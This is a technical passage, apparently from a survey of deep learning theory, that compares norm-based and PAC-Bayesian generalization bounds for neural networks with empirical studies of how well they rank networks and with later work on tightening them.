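For a random square layer, the cushion $\mu$ is about $1/\sqrt h$, so the layer leaves the relative error unchanged. With 1,024 units, the cushion is about 1/32. If training raised it to 1/16, the layer would reduce a relative error of 10% to 5%. The cushion is at most one over the square root of the stable rank, so a large cushion requires a low stable rank. It also requires signals that lie along the few directions the matrix stretches strongly.

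In VGG-19, the layer cushion was considerably larger after training than with random weights, especially from the eighth layer upward, where most of the weights are. The other properties that Arora and colleagues measured, such as how much of the signal ReLU removes, remained favourable but did not improve in the same way. They concluded that the layer cushion was the main reason the network generalized well. Results from AlexNet, a smaller image network, support this conclusion, since its cushions were larger after training on true labels than after training on random ones.

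A strong first singular direction amplifies the signal and hardly affects random noise, but spectral norms alone do not capture this difference. The strong direction raises the layer's spectral norm, so the proof assumes that the layer magnifies noise more. The stable rank falls, which compensates within that layer. But the Lipschitz product also rises, which increases the assumed magnification of noise from every other layer.

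### The estimate of $10^{15}$ for VGG-19

Arora and colleagues also calculated the earlier norm-based bounds for VGG-19. The smallest, from the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, was about $10^{15}$. This number is not an error rate. It plays the role of a number of parameters, and one compares it with the number of training examples. The added term is roughly the square root of their ratio, which for 50,000 examples is

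$$\sqrt{\frac{10^{15}}{50{,}000}}\approx140{,}000.$$

The estimate omits the depth and logarithmic factors, yet it is still far above the estimate from parameter counting. Arora and colleagues concede that the omission makes the comparison somewhat unfair, but including these factors would only increase the norm-based estimate. The same measure is about $4\times10^{10}$ for the random five-layer example.

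Arora and colleagues' bound replaces the spectral norms with quantities such as the layer cushion, which reduces the estimate by many orders of magnitude. But *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) lists both that bound and Theorem 1 as vacuous on MNIST and ImageNet.

### Growth with width

The factor of $\sqrt h$ in Theorem 1 suggests that wider networks get worse values. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of between $2^6=64$ and $2^{15}=32{,}768$ units on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. A width of 128 was enough for zero training error, and test error kept falling at much larger widths. As width increased, the earlier norm-based measures fell at first and then rose substantially.

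Different norms cause the rise in different bounds. The product of Frobenius norms rises mainly because of the random initialization. Every hidden unit starts with a random weight vector, so adding units increases the Frobenius norm of the first layer even if training hardly changes their weights.

Measuring each matrix from its initial value removes this effect. The Frobenius norm of the change in the first layer fell as the networks became wider. Each unit in a wide network changed very little, and its weight vector pointed in nearly the same direction after training as before. In the small networks, the initial and trained weight vectors of a unit were almost at right angles.

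Even so, Bartlett and colleagues' bound grew, because it uses the (2,1)-norm of the change, which adds up the lengths of the changes in all the units. If each of the $h$ units changes by a length $c$, the Frobenius norm of the change is $c\sqrt h$ and the (2,1)-norm is $ch$. If $c$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt h$ but slower than $1/h$ as $h$ grows, the Frobenius norm falls while the (2,1)-norm rises. In the trained networks, the changes were spread over most of the units. The (2,1)-norm would have stayed low if the large changes had been confined to a few units.

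Neyshabur, Li and colleagues used a version of Theorem 1 that also measures the weights from their initial values. This version uses the smaller Frobenius norm but multiplies it by $\sqrt h$, which grows by a factor of about 23 between 64 and 32,768 units. The weights' distance from their initial values shrinks, but this offsets only part of the growth in $\sqrt h$, so the bound's value increased with width while the test error fell.

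## Testing whether the bound ranks networks correctly

A bound with a value of a million could still be useful if it were consistently larger for networks that generalize worse. One could then use it to choose between networks, and the correct ranking would support the noise-tolerance explanation behind the proof. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues found that the bound grows with width, which is evidence against such a consistent ranking, but width is only one of many choices that affect generalization.

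### Comparing a measure with the generalization gap

A complexity measure is a number computed from a trained network and its training data that should rise with the generalization gap. Only the order of its values matters here, so constant factors drop out. Consider four invented networks:

| Network | Layers | Learning rate | Measure | Generalization gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.01 | 40 | 12 |
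| B | 2 | 0.001 | 30 | 14 |
| C | 8 | 0.01 | 20 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 0.001 | 10 | 8 |

Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$ compares the networks in pairs. It is the number of pairs that the measure and the gap put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1, and a measure unrelated to the gap scores about 0. In the example, the measure is right about A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D and wrong about A–B and C–D, so

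$$\tau=\frac{4-2}{6}\approx0.33.$$

This positive value is misleading because all four agreements come from comparing a shallow network with a deep one. For the two pairs that differ only in learning rate, the measure gives the wrong order.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) therefore also calculates $\tau$ within groups of networks that differ in a single training choice. The score for each choice is the average $\tau$ over its groups, and $\Psi$ is the average of these scores. In the example, the learning rate scores −1 and depth scores 1, so $\Psi=0$. In the paper's collection of networks, a measure that captured depth perfectly and was otherwise random would reach $\tau=0.362$ but only $\Psi=0.11$.

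The comparison also needs every network to stop training at the same loss. If they all train for the same number of steps instead, some fit the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone can predict much of the generalization gap. Jiang and colleagues stop each run when the cross-entropy loss reaches 0.01, where the network typically gives the correct class a probability of about 99%. They prefer this to stopping at zero training error because the error is noisier than the loss and no longer distinguishes networks once it reaches zero.

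### Normalized margins on true and random labels

The favourable evidence comes from Bartlett and colleagues, who trained AlexNet using plain stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 and without weight decay, batch normalization or any other regularization. They used the same settings for every data set, with both true and random labels.

Their comparison uses the margins of all training examples, divided by the quantity that appears in their theorem:

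$$\bar\gamma=\frac{m\,\gamma}{\|X\|\,R}.$$

Here $R$ is the spectral complexity and $\|X\|$ is the combined length of the training inputs. Apart from logarithms, the complexity term in the theorem is $1/\bar\gamma$, and the margin loss is the fraction of examples whose normalized margin is at most $\bar\gamma$. The distribution of normalized margins therefore determines the bound. If one network's distribution lies entirely to the right of another's, the first network's bound is smaller at every choice of margin.

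On CIFAR-10, the raw margins looked similar for true and random labels. After normalization, the two distributions separated, with larger margins for the true labels. The normalized margins also ordered other data sets sensibly. MNIST, on which many methods reach about 1% test error, had much larger normalized margins than CIFAR-10. Randomly labelled MNIST had slightly smaller normalized margins than randomly labelled CIFAR-10.

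The Lipschitz product was higher for random labels than for true ones, as it should be, but it kept growing during training after the generalization gap had levelled off. Dividing it by the margin removed this growth, and the distribution of normalized margins stabilized even though the weights kept changing.

Two other results are harder to interpret. Networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had normalized margins much like those of networks trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues note that the test error on CIFAR-100 was also large. But a network can learn to predict the labels of unseen CIFAR-100 images better than chance, which it can't do when labels are random, so a precise measure should differ between the two cases. Adding weight decay did not visibly shift the margins on CIFAR-10. That agrees with the small effect weight decay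 usually has on test error, but a measure insensitive to such changes would give the same result.

### Why random labels are a weak test

In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the small AlexNet had a generalization gap of 24 percentage points on true labels and 90 on random ones. Someone choosing between networks for the same task usually has to detect much smaller differences, of a few points.

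Random labels are also harder to fit than true labels, so anything that reflects the difficulty of fitting can separate the two. For example, networks generally take more training steps to fit random labels, so a high step count would correctly indicate poor generalization. But among the networks that Jiang and colleagues trained on real labels, those that took longer to reach a cross-entropy of 0.1 tended to have smaller gaps ($\tau=-0.264$). The step count would therefore pass the random-label test but tend to rank ordinary networks in the wrong order.

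### Thousands of networks on real labels

Jiang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, without adding shifted or mirrored copies of the images. They used every combination of three values for each of seven choices, or $3^7=2{,}187$ networks: batch size (the number of examples per update), dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. All the networks used batch normalization, which the researchers folded into the weights before computing any norms. Fewer than 5% of the runs failed to reach the stopping point.

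The table below gives the scores of three measures. The first is a spectral bound similar to that of Bartlett and colleagues, with the reference matrices set to zero. The second compares the layers' Frobenius norms with their spectral norms, as the stable rank does. The third measures sharpness directly. It is the inverse of the largest change to the weights, relative to their size, that keeps the training error below about 10% even in the most harmful direction a search finds.

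| Choice varied | Spectral bound | Frobenius relative to spectral | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | −0.262 | 0.563 | 0.570 |
| Dropout | −0.762 | 0.351 | 0.148 |
| Learning rate | −0.665 | 0.744 | 0.762 |
| Depth | −0.908 | −0.898 | 0.824 |
| Optimizer | −0.131 | 0.326 | 0.297 |
| Weight decay | −0.073 | 0.665 | 0.741 |
| Width | −0.240 | −0.053 | 0.269 |
| Average over choices, $\Psi$ | −0.434 | 0.243 | 0.516 |
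| All pairs, $\tau$ | −0.537 | −0.008 | 0.484 |

The spectral bound has a negative score for every choice. Ignoring ties, $\tau=-0.537$ means it ranks about 77% of pairs incorrectly. Reversing its rankings would give 0.537, which is higher than the score for sharpness. The negative scores don't contradict the theorem, because an upper bound can hold for every network and still be larger for those that generalize better.

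Deeper networks in this collection nearly always had smaller generalization gaps, so a measure that always increases with depth, such as the number of parameters, scores −0.909 for depth. The spectral bound scores almost the same, −0.908, because it contains a product over layers, which is usually larger when there are more layers.

The failure with dropout was less expected. More dropout usually reduced the generalization gap but increased the norms. Jiang and colleagues suggest that randomness in training can enlarge the weights while improving generalization, whereas a norm-based explanation predicts that networks with larger weights generalize worse.

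The Lipschitz product seems to cause most of the misranking. It scores $\tau=-0.559$ alone and $-0.570$ when divided by the margin. The ratio of Frobenius to spectral norms ranks networks correctly more often than not for five of the seven choices. Measuring the weights from their initial values should help in theory, but it made the spectral bound's score slightly worse.

Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by their true gaps plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, to judge how high a score is achievable. This ranking scored $\Psi=0.487$, slightly below the sharpness measure's 0.516. When they repeated the study on SVHN, the spectral bound scored $\tau=-0.616$ and the sharpness measure scored 0.568.

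Sharpness is closely related to the noise tolerance in the proof of Theorem 1. A measure that uses random noise instead of the most harmful direction also correlated positively with the gap ($\tau=0.293$). So it seems that noise tolerance is informative about generalization and that the spectral norms estimate this tolerance poorly. This fits the previous section's finding that the Lipschitz product greatly overstates how much noise spreads on real inputs.

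The networks Jiang and colleagues tested were fairly small and all of one type, and Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, point out that the study did not systematically vary the data. They argue that a good theory should predict the effects of changing the difficulty of the data, the number of examples, the architecture and the training algorithm. Bartlett and colleagues had tested mainly the first of these, and Jiang and colleagues the last two.

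### Judging a measure by its failures

In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue that a theory should be judged by where it does worst, because a measure with a good average can still fail badly under particular conditions. They compare pairs of settings that differ in one choice and train ten networks with different random seeds at each setting, which gives 100 comparisons for each pair. The sign error is the fraction of these comparisons in which the measure predicts the wrong direction of change in generalization error, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

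One study tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN in about 1.6 million comparisons, varying the learning rate, width, depth, data set and number of training examples. Every measure, including those based on sharpness, had a sign error of 1 for at least one pair of settings. On average, spectral measures did poorly and measures based on weight noise and the path norm did well, which agrees with some earlier results. The path norm is the square root of the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the product of the squared weights along each path.

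Even the better measures are unreliable for some individual changes to a network. One based on weight noise correctly predicted the effect of going from three layers to four, but failed completely for the step from four to five. Nearly all its failures on depth came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted heavily. When depth changed on CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than chance on average, although Jiang and colleagues had found several that did. The two studies used different ranges of settings, and most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout.

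Dziugaite and colleagues also removed comparisons in which the generalization gaps differed by less than the measurement noise. For width, this left only 328 of 4,000 pairs of settings, because widening these already large networks barely changed their generalization. Jiang and colleagues kept these noisy comparisons, so their scores partly reflect random differences. That might explain some of the low scores for width, but random differences alone would push scores toward zero and could not produce the spectral bound's strongly negative results elsewhere.

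Requiring a bound to succeed in every setting is severe, since one failure among thousands of settings is enough to reject the bound. Valle-Pérez and Louis argue that the right standard depends on how the bound will be used. The choice makes little difference for the spectral bound, which does poorly by both standards.

### Changing the measure without changing the error

A measure can also vary when generalization does not. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, with a learning rate of 0.01. After the network had fitted all the training data, the spectral-norm distance from the initial weights kept rising under the optimizer Adam but slowly fell under stochastic gradient descent with momentum, although the test errors were similar.

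The path norm varied far more, despite its good record in the earlier studies. On the smallest training sets, it was around 100,000 with stochastic gradient descent and around 0.1 with Adam at the same learning rate. Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised it above 100,000. These changes had little effect on the test error.

In a network with normalization layers, multiplying the weights by a constant can leave every prediction unchanged. Zhang and Louis prove that, for such networks, two training schedules can produce the same function at every step while the weights in one grow exponentially relative to the other. A norm computed from the raw weights would then differ enormously between the two runs. This arbitrary difference in scale is easy to avoid by folding the normalization into the weights before computing the norm, as Jiang and colleagues did.

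Stability alone does not make a measure useful. The number of parameters does not change with the optimizer, but it incorrectly predicts the effect of depth. Zhang and Louis found that a measure based on weight noise was fairly stable under changes to training but gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. By contrast, the spectral bound separated easy data from hard data in the experiments by Bartlett and colleagues, but it ranked the effects of training choices incorrectly.

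### Controlling the normalized margin

Correlations cannot show whether larger normalized margins cause better generalization, because a training choice may affect both independently. Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, tested this by setting the margin directly. They rescaled every input to the same length, used a squared loss that pushes each margin toward a chosen target, and reset every layer's Frobenius norm to a fixed value after each training step. When the loss reaches zero, the margins divided by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms have exactly the chosen values, but the method controls the spectrally normalized margins only loosely.

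They first repeated the comparison of true and random labels on 1,000 MNIST images. Without limits on the weights, the result matched that of Bartlett and colleagues. The network trained on true labels had larger spectrally normalized margins and higher test accuracy (81%, compared with 8.3% for random labels). They then fixed the weight norms and set a target margin of 100 for the random labels and 1 for the true ones. The network trained on random labels now had the larger normalized margins, but its test accuracy was only 10%, compared with 81% for true labels.

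This reversal limits how tight any bound of this kind can be. The two networks had the same architecture and the same number of examples, so the random-label network, which has larger normalized margins, gets the smaller bound. Barring an unlucky sample, that bound must be at least 0.9, the network's actual error rate. The bound for the other network must then also be at least 0.9, although that network misclassifies only 19% of new images. Sharpening the constants cannot bring it below 0.9, because the argument depends only on which bound is smaller.

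In a second experiment, Farhang and colleagues trained two networks on the same 500 correctly labeled images with the same target margins, but gave one of them 1,000 additional images with random labels. On the 500 shared images, the two networks had similar distributions of Frobenius-normalized margins, but their test accuracies were 81% and 35%. A bound on test error that depends only on these margins gives both networks about the same value, which must be at least 0.65 to be valid for the less accurate one.

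Both experiments involve random labels, so their results may not apply to ordinary training. A third experiment does not use random labels. Farhang and colleagues drew random weights until a network correctly classified five MNIST images, then trained a second network to reproduce its outputs on those images. Across 1,000 such pairs, the two methods gave different average test accuracies at some widths, even though the normalized margins were almost identical. The training method therefore affects generalization in ways that the margin does not capture, at least on such a tiny problem.

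Larger margins did help in more ordinary training. Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 1,000 correctly labelled MNIST images and varied the normalized margin by changing the scale of the initial weights, the target margin with unconstrained weights, or the target margin with fixed norms. Test accuracy rose with the normalized margin in all three cases. The three accuracy curves nearly coincided when plotted against the target margin divided by the product of Frobenius norms.

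They explain this without a worst-case bound. In a very wide network with random weights of scale $\sigma$, conditioned on fitting the data with margin $\gamma$, the prediction for a new input has a mean proportional to $\gamma$ and a spread proportional to $\sigma^d$. When $\gamma/\sigma^d$ is small, random variation dominates the prediction. Averaging several independent networks should reduce that variation without increasing any network's margin. In their experiments on classifying digits as even or odd, averaging many small-margin networks did raise accuracy to that of a single large-margin network.

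So the normalized margin can help predict generalization among networks trained the same way and still be a poor guide when training methods differ. Dziugaite and colleagues describe something similar for linear classifiers trained to maximize the margin. The length of the resulting weight vector can indicate how well the classifier generalizes, but rescaling the vector afterwards changes its length without changing any predictions. The data and the training rule determine the length, so it may predict the error without causing it. Normalizing the margin removes the problem with rescaling, but the experiments with controlled margins show that the margin's relationship to the error can still depend on how the network was trained.

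### Penalizing norms and sharpness

Another approach is to penalize large spectral norms during training or to limit them directly. Zhang and Louis cite work by Yoshida and Miyato and by Gouk and colleagues as evidence that limiting a network's Lipschitz constant often improves test performance. This is weaker support for the theorem than for the method, because the theorem also depends on the margin. If a penalty halves both the Lipschitz product and the margins, the normalized margin does not change. A penalty may also help for another reason, such as making training more stable. Newhouse and colleagues found that a far smaller Lipschitz product left accuracy on CIFAR-10 unchanged, but they did not hold the margins fixed, so their experiments do not isolate the effect of the normalized margin either.

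Sharpness-aware minimization penalizes sensitivity to weight changes instead. At each step it looks for nearby weights with a high training loss, then updates the weights to lower the loss there. Zhang and Louis report that this typically improves accuracy. This result supports the idea that tolerance to weight noise is useful, but it does not show that spectral norms estimate that tolerance well.

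If the penalty failed, the result would also be hard to interpret, as Jiang and colleagues warn. The penalty might make training harder, so that the measure never falls, or ordinary training might already keep the measure low, so that the penalty has little effect.

### Why gradient descent can increase margins

Ordinary training may favour large normalized margins without any penalty. Farhang and colleagues cite a result by Soudry and colleagues (2018) that gradient descent can favour the largest normalized margin in certain problems. The simplest case is a linear classifier whose training data can be separated perfectly. With the exponential loss $e^{-\text{margin}}$, an example's influence on the next update is proportional to its loss. Suppose two inputs of equal length have margins 1 and 2. The first has $e\approx2.7$ times as much influence as the second. If the weight vector grows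 tenfold, the margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio becomes $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$. The updates then go almost entirely toward increasing the smallest margin.

An argument due to Lyu and Li extends part of this to ReLU networks without biases. Let $q_j(w)$ be the margin on example $j$ and $\ell=\sum_j e^{-q_j(w)}$ the total loss. Multiplying all weights by $\alpha$ multiplies every margin by $\alpha^d$, and differentiating this rule at $\alpha=1$ gives $\langle w,\nabla q_j\rangle=d\,q_j$. Assume that the weights follow the negative gradient continuously, as if the steps were infinitely small. Then

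$$\frac{\mathrm d}{\mathrm dt}\ln\|w\|=\frac{d\,\nu}{\|w\|^2},\qquad \nu=\sum_j q_j\,e^{-q_j}.$$

The quantity $-\ln\ell$ is a smooth stand-in for the smallest margin and lies at most $\ln m$ below it. No margin is smaller than $-\ln\ell$, so $\nu\ge\ell\,(-\ln\ell)$. Once $\ell<1$, this gives

$$\frac{\mathrm d}{\mathrm dt}\ln(-\ln\ell)=\frac{\|\nabla\ell\|^2}{\ell\,(-\ln\ell)}\ge\frac{\|\nabla\ell\|^2}{\nu}\ge\frac{\langle w,\nabla\ell\rangle^2}{\|w\|^2\,\nu}=\frac{d^2\nu}{\|w\|^2}=d\,\frac{\mathrm d}{\mathrm dt}\ln\|w\|.$$

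The smoothed margin therefore grows at least as fast, in relative terms, as $\|w\|^d$, and their ratio never falls. (ReLU has a kink at zero, which a full proof has to treat separately.)

This supports one link in the explanation behind Theorem 1, the claim that training increases normalized margins, but only under these assumptions. The condition $\ell<1$ means that the network already classifies every training example correctly. The ratio also divides by $\|w\|^d$, whereas the theorem uses the Lipschitz product $\Lambda$. Since $\Lambda\le(\|w\|/\sqrt d)^d$, a rising ratio raises a lower bound on the margin divided by $\Lambda$, but that quantity can still fall.

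The argument also does not depend on whether the labels are correct. Gradient descent increases the ratio on random labels too, so the increase alone cannot explain generalization. The size of the margin the data allow matters, and it explains the result Bartlett and colleagues got when they compared true and random labels on networks trained in the usual way.

Practical optimizers can behave differently. When Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the path norm divided by the margin fell after the network had fitted the training data. With Adam at the same learning rate, this ratio rose, so the normalized margin became smaller. ResNet-50 has normalization layers, which the argument above does not cover, and the path norm is a different measure of scale from $\|w\|^d$. Still, test errors remained similar under the two optimizers even though their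 normalized margins moved in opposite directions.

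## Tightening the bound

Theorem 1 is loose for several reasons: the random starting weights, the worst-case stretching, the equal noise in every weight, and the assumption that a layer may use all its directions. Researchers have worked on most of these, but a fix can shrink the bound by many orders of magnitude and still leave it above 1. Some of the improved bounds cover only a simplified copy of the network, or contain quantities that nobody can calculate from the training data.

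### Distance from the starting weights

In a wide network, most of the weights' squared length comes from the random initialization. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues therefore measured the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network from its starting matrix $W_1^0$. With $C$ classes and inputs of length 1, their added term is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\left[\frac{\|W_2\|_F\big(\|W_1^0\|_2+\sqrt C\,\|W_1-W_1^0\|_F\big)}{\gamma}+\sqrt h\,\right].$$

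The proof bounds the Rademacher complexity one hidden unit at a time. It limits how far each unit's incoming weights can move and the norm of its outgoing weights, so a unit that hardly moves contributes very little. The $\sqrt h$ is a separate term in this bound, whereas in Theorem 1 it multiplies the norms of the weights. This term arises because the limits are chosen before seeing the data, so the proof takes a union bound over the possible combinations of limits. The number of combinations for $h$ units is exponential in $h$, which adds about $h/m$ under the square root.

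In their experiments, this bound kept falling as the networks became wider, unlike earlier norm-based bounds, but they called its values very loose. The separate $\sqrt h$ term also matters at large widths. With $h = 32{,}768$ units and $m = 50{,}000$ examples, $\sqrt{h/m}$ is 0.81 before any constants.

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, remove that term and replace the product of Frobenius norms. For a network with one output, let $w_j$ be the incoming weights of hidden unit $j$, $w_j^0$ their starting values and $v_j$ the outgoing weight. Their bound uses a path norm measured from the start,

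$$\kappa=\sum_{j=1}^h|v_j|\,\|w_j-w_j^0\|.$$

This is never larger than $\|W_2\|_F\,\|W_1-W_1^0\|_F$. Suppose a network has 1,024 hidden units with outgoing weights of 1/32 each, and training moves the first layer by a Frobenius distance of 1. The last column uses the (2,1)-norm, as Bartlett and colleagues do.

| Units that move | Path norm | Frobenius norms | (2,1)-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, by 1 | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
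| All 1,024 units, by 1/32 each | 1 | 1 | 32 |

The usual proof for path norms factors the length of $w_j$ out of the ReLU, which doesn't work when the relevant length is that of $w_j-w_j^0$. Lei and Xie instead sort the possible weight changes by size into rings, each twice as wide as the one before. Within a ring, dividing a unit's change in output by the length of its change in weights loosens the bound by at most a factor of 2. Taking the union over all rings and units then adds a term that grows only with the square root of $\ln h$. They treat very small changes separately, and their proof requires only that the activation function have bounded slope.

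They also prove a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of networks with bounded Frobenius norms. It matches their upper bound up to a logarithmic factor, so a better analysis of the same class could not improve the upper bound much.

### Where the shallow-network bound is below 1

Lei and Xie calculated their bound, including all its constants, for networks trained to tell the digit 1 from 7 in MNIST (13,007 images) or airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10 (10,000 images). The networks had one hidden layer of 64 to 262,144 units on MNIST, and up to 131,072 on CIFAR-10. The largest network had about 268 million weights. Lei and Xie stopped training once the training error fell below 0.1 or after a fixed number of epochs, and repeated each run with five random seeds. Their bound was below 1 at every width, and no other bound in their comparison was below 1 in all settings.

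These values bound the generalization gap of a loss that is 1 when the prediction is wrong, falls linearly as the margin grows from 0 to 1, and is 0 for larger margins. Adding the training value of this loss gives a bound on the test error. With two classes, a total above 0.5 exceeds the error rate of guessing on balanced data.

The formula shows how much room there is. For inputs of length 1 and two classes, it reads

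$$\frac{2a\,(\|W_2\|_F+1)}{\sqrt m}+\frac{2(\kappa+1)\,(2+\sqrt5+c\,s)}{\sqrt m}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(q/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $a$ is the root-mean-square length of the hidden activations before training, and $s^2$ is the share of the inputs' squared length that lies along their strongest common direction. The number $c$ is about 11.6 at the largest width, and $q$ is a product of norms that enters only through its logarithm.

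On the MNIST task, the middle term is between $0.08(\kappa+1)$ and $0.28(\kappa+1)$, depending on $s$. The last term is about 0.06 with typical norms and $\delta=0.01$, and the first is about 0.04 if $a=1$ and $\|W_2\|_F=1.4$. When the middle term is at the top of its range, the bound on the gap is about 0.94 for a path norm of 2, but it exceeds 1 and is vacuous for a path norm of 3.

The scale of the initialization also matters. Lei and Xie state that the first term does not grow with width under Kaiming (He) initialization. This holds if the first layer's initial weights have variance $2/h$. If their variance is instead 2 divided by the number of inputs, also a common convention, $a$ grows with $\sqrt h$. With 262,144 units and 1,024 inputs, $a$ is 16 and the first term alone is about 0.67.

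This bound is below 1, holds for the trained network, and uses only norms, data and margins. It covers networks with one hidden layer, and extending it to deeper ones is still an open question. The calculated values are only for two-class problems.

### Compressing with the help of the data

For deep networks, the Lipschitz product is a more serious problem than the starting weights. Arora and colleagues turn their measurements of fading noise into a bound that avoids it. With high probability, a compressed version of the network has a test error of at most

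$$\hat L_\gamma(f_w)+\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{c^2d^2\max_x\|f_w(x)\|^2}{\gamma^2\,m}\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{1}{\mu_i^2\,\mu_{i\to}^2}}\right).$$

The maximum is over the training inputs, so the bound uses the largest output the network produces on them instead of the worst case $B\Lambda$. The layer cushion $\mu_i$ is the one defined earlier, and the interlayer cushion $\mu_{i\to}$ is its counterpart for the layers after layer $i$. The constant $c$, unrelated to the one above, limits how much of the signal's length ReLU removes. The theorem also requires the network to respond almost linearly to small noise around the training examples.

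The proof compresses a weight matrix by recording its inner products with a fixed set of random sign matrices and rebuilding an approximation from them. The error behaves like random noise, which the later layers dampen. Larger cushions allow a larger error, so fewer inner products are needed. Counting the possible values of these inner products gives the bound, as in the other compression proof.

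For the random five-layer network from earlier, with $B=\gamma$, both cushions are about 1/32. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the added term is about 93, compared with 4,230 for Theorem 1. If training doubled every layer cushion, the added term would fall to 47. But the interlayer cushion is at most $1/\sqrt h$ by definition, and the layer cushion is at most 1, so the number of parameters in the bound cannot fall much below $d^3h$. Golowich and colleagues noted the same obstacle for Theorem 1. The bound is still vacuous on real networks.

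The guarantee also applies only to the compressed network. In the truncation proof, the scores stayed close to the original network's on every input in the ball, but this compression preserves them only on the training inputs. The original and compressed networks might disagree on a new image, and the theorem does not limit how often.

### Guarantees for the original network

To certify the original network, a proof has to show that the network's resistance to noise on the training data carries over to new data. *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) lists the properties that make a network resistant to noise, such as the lengths of its hidden activations and the size of its Jacobians (the matrices of derivatives between layers). It then shows, layer by layer, that if these properties hold with room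 to spare on the training examples, they also hold on most new ones. A noise argument similar to Lemma 1 then applies to the trained network itself, without a product of spectral norms.

The proof also requires the input to every ReLU unit to stay away from zero on the training data, because noise can switch a unit on or off if its input is close to zero. The bound contains the inverse of the smallest absolute value among these inputs. This condition is demanding for a large network. Four hidden layers of 1,024 units, applied to 60,000 examples, produce about 246 million ReLU inputs. If these were roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the smallest absolute value would be around $5\times10^{-9}$.

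Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent sample complexity of deep neural networks via Lipschitz augmentation*, achieve something similar by changing the loss. Their augmented loss is large when the network's margin is small or when a hidden activation or Jacobian exceeds a chosen limit. Wherever the limits hold, the network stretches distances only moderately, so the augmented loss varies slowly with the weights and a small set of networks covers the class. Because the augmented loss is never smaller than the ordinary one, a bound on its test value also bounds the test error of the original network.

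Ledent and colleagues use this technique to replace $B\Lambda$ in the term for layer $i$ by

$$B_{i-1}\,\|W_i\|_2\,\|W_{i+1}\|_2\cdots\|W_d\|_2,$$

where $B_{i-1}$ is the largest length of the signal entering layer $i$ on the training data, or 1 if that is larger. In the random five-layer example with $B=1$, the signal keeps a length of about 1 until the last layer. The factor for the fifth layer drops from 181 to 2.8 and for the third layer to about 23, but for the first layer it remains 181. Measuring activations alone therefore removes only the stretching before each layer. Wei and Ma's Jacobian terms also replace the stretching after it.

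Their main theorem requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. ReLU's slope jumps at zero, so hidden inputs near zero are again a problem, because a small change in the weights can change the Jacobian abruptly.

In *Improved sample complexities for deep networks and robust classification via an all-layer margin* (2020), Wei and Ma replace the output margin itself. They add a disturbance $\delta_i$ to every layer, scaled by the length of that layer's input:

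$$z_i=f_i(z_{i-1})+\delta_i\,\|z_{i-1}\|,\qquad z_0=x.$$

The all-layer margin of an example is the smallest value of $\sqrt{\|\delta_1\|^2+\dots+\|\delta_d\|^2}$ over layer perturbations $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_d$ that make the network misclassify it. For a one-layer network, it equals the ordinary margin divided by $\sqrt2\,\|x\|$. The one-layer example in the first section has a margin of 1.4 on the input (0.8, 0.6), so its all-layer margin is 0.99.

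With more layers, the all-layer margin reflects how the network responds near that example, so the bound doesn't need a product of worst cases. The generalization bound applies to the original network and combines the all-layer margins of the training examples with a sum, not a product, of the layers' complexities. However, finding the smallest disturbance exactly is difficult in a deep network, and a search may find one that is too large, which would make the calculated bound too small. Smooth activations allow a safe estimate from Jacobians and activation lengths.

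These results improve on Theorem 1 by weakening the exponential dependence on depth. They do not by themselves bring the bound's value below 1, because factors for the size of each layer remain.

### Different noise for different weights

Yi and colleagues keep the PAC-Bayesian proof but let the noise vary. The weights $w$ receive Gaussian noise $u$ with covariance $\sigma^2R$ instead of $\sigma^2I$. A sensitivity matrix $A$ describes how much the noise can affect the output, through the requirement

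$$\|f_{w+u}(x)-f_w(x)\|_\infty\le\|Au\|$$

for every input in the ball, where the left side is the largest change in any score. Minimizing an upper limit on the KL divergence then gives a formula for the noise,

$$R=\Big(I+\frac{16\,\kappa_0\|w\|^2}{\gamma^2}A^\top A\Big)^{-1},\qquad\kappa_0\approx4.05,$$

which puts less noise in the directions where $A$ is large. What the method gains depends entirely on the choice of $A$.

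The simplest choice makes $A$ a multiple of the identity within each layer. It gives the bound

$$\hat L_\gamma(f_w)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d^2h^2}{m}\Big(\frac{B\Lambda}{\gamma}\Big)^2S+\frac{\ln(dm/\delta)}{m}}\right),$$

again with the second term divided by $m$ only. It has $h^2$ where Theorem 1 has $h\ln(dh)$, so it is worse for wide networks. The reason is that the proof bounds the spectral norm of the noise matrix by its Frobenius norm, which is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt h/2$. The noise does not become more flexible in exchange. After balancing, all layers have the same spectral norm, so the formula for $R$ again gives every weight the same noise. With the constants from the proof, the smallest possible added term for the five-layer network is about 10,800, compared with 273 for Theorem 1.

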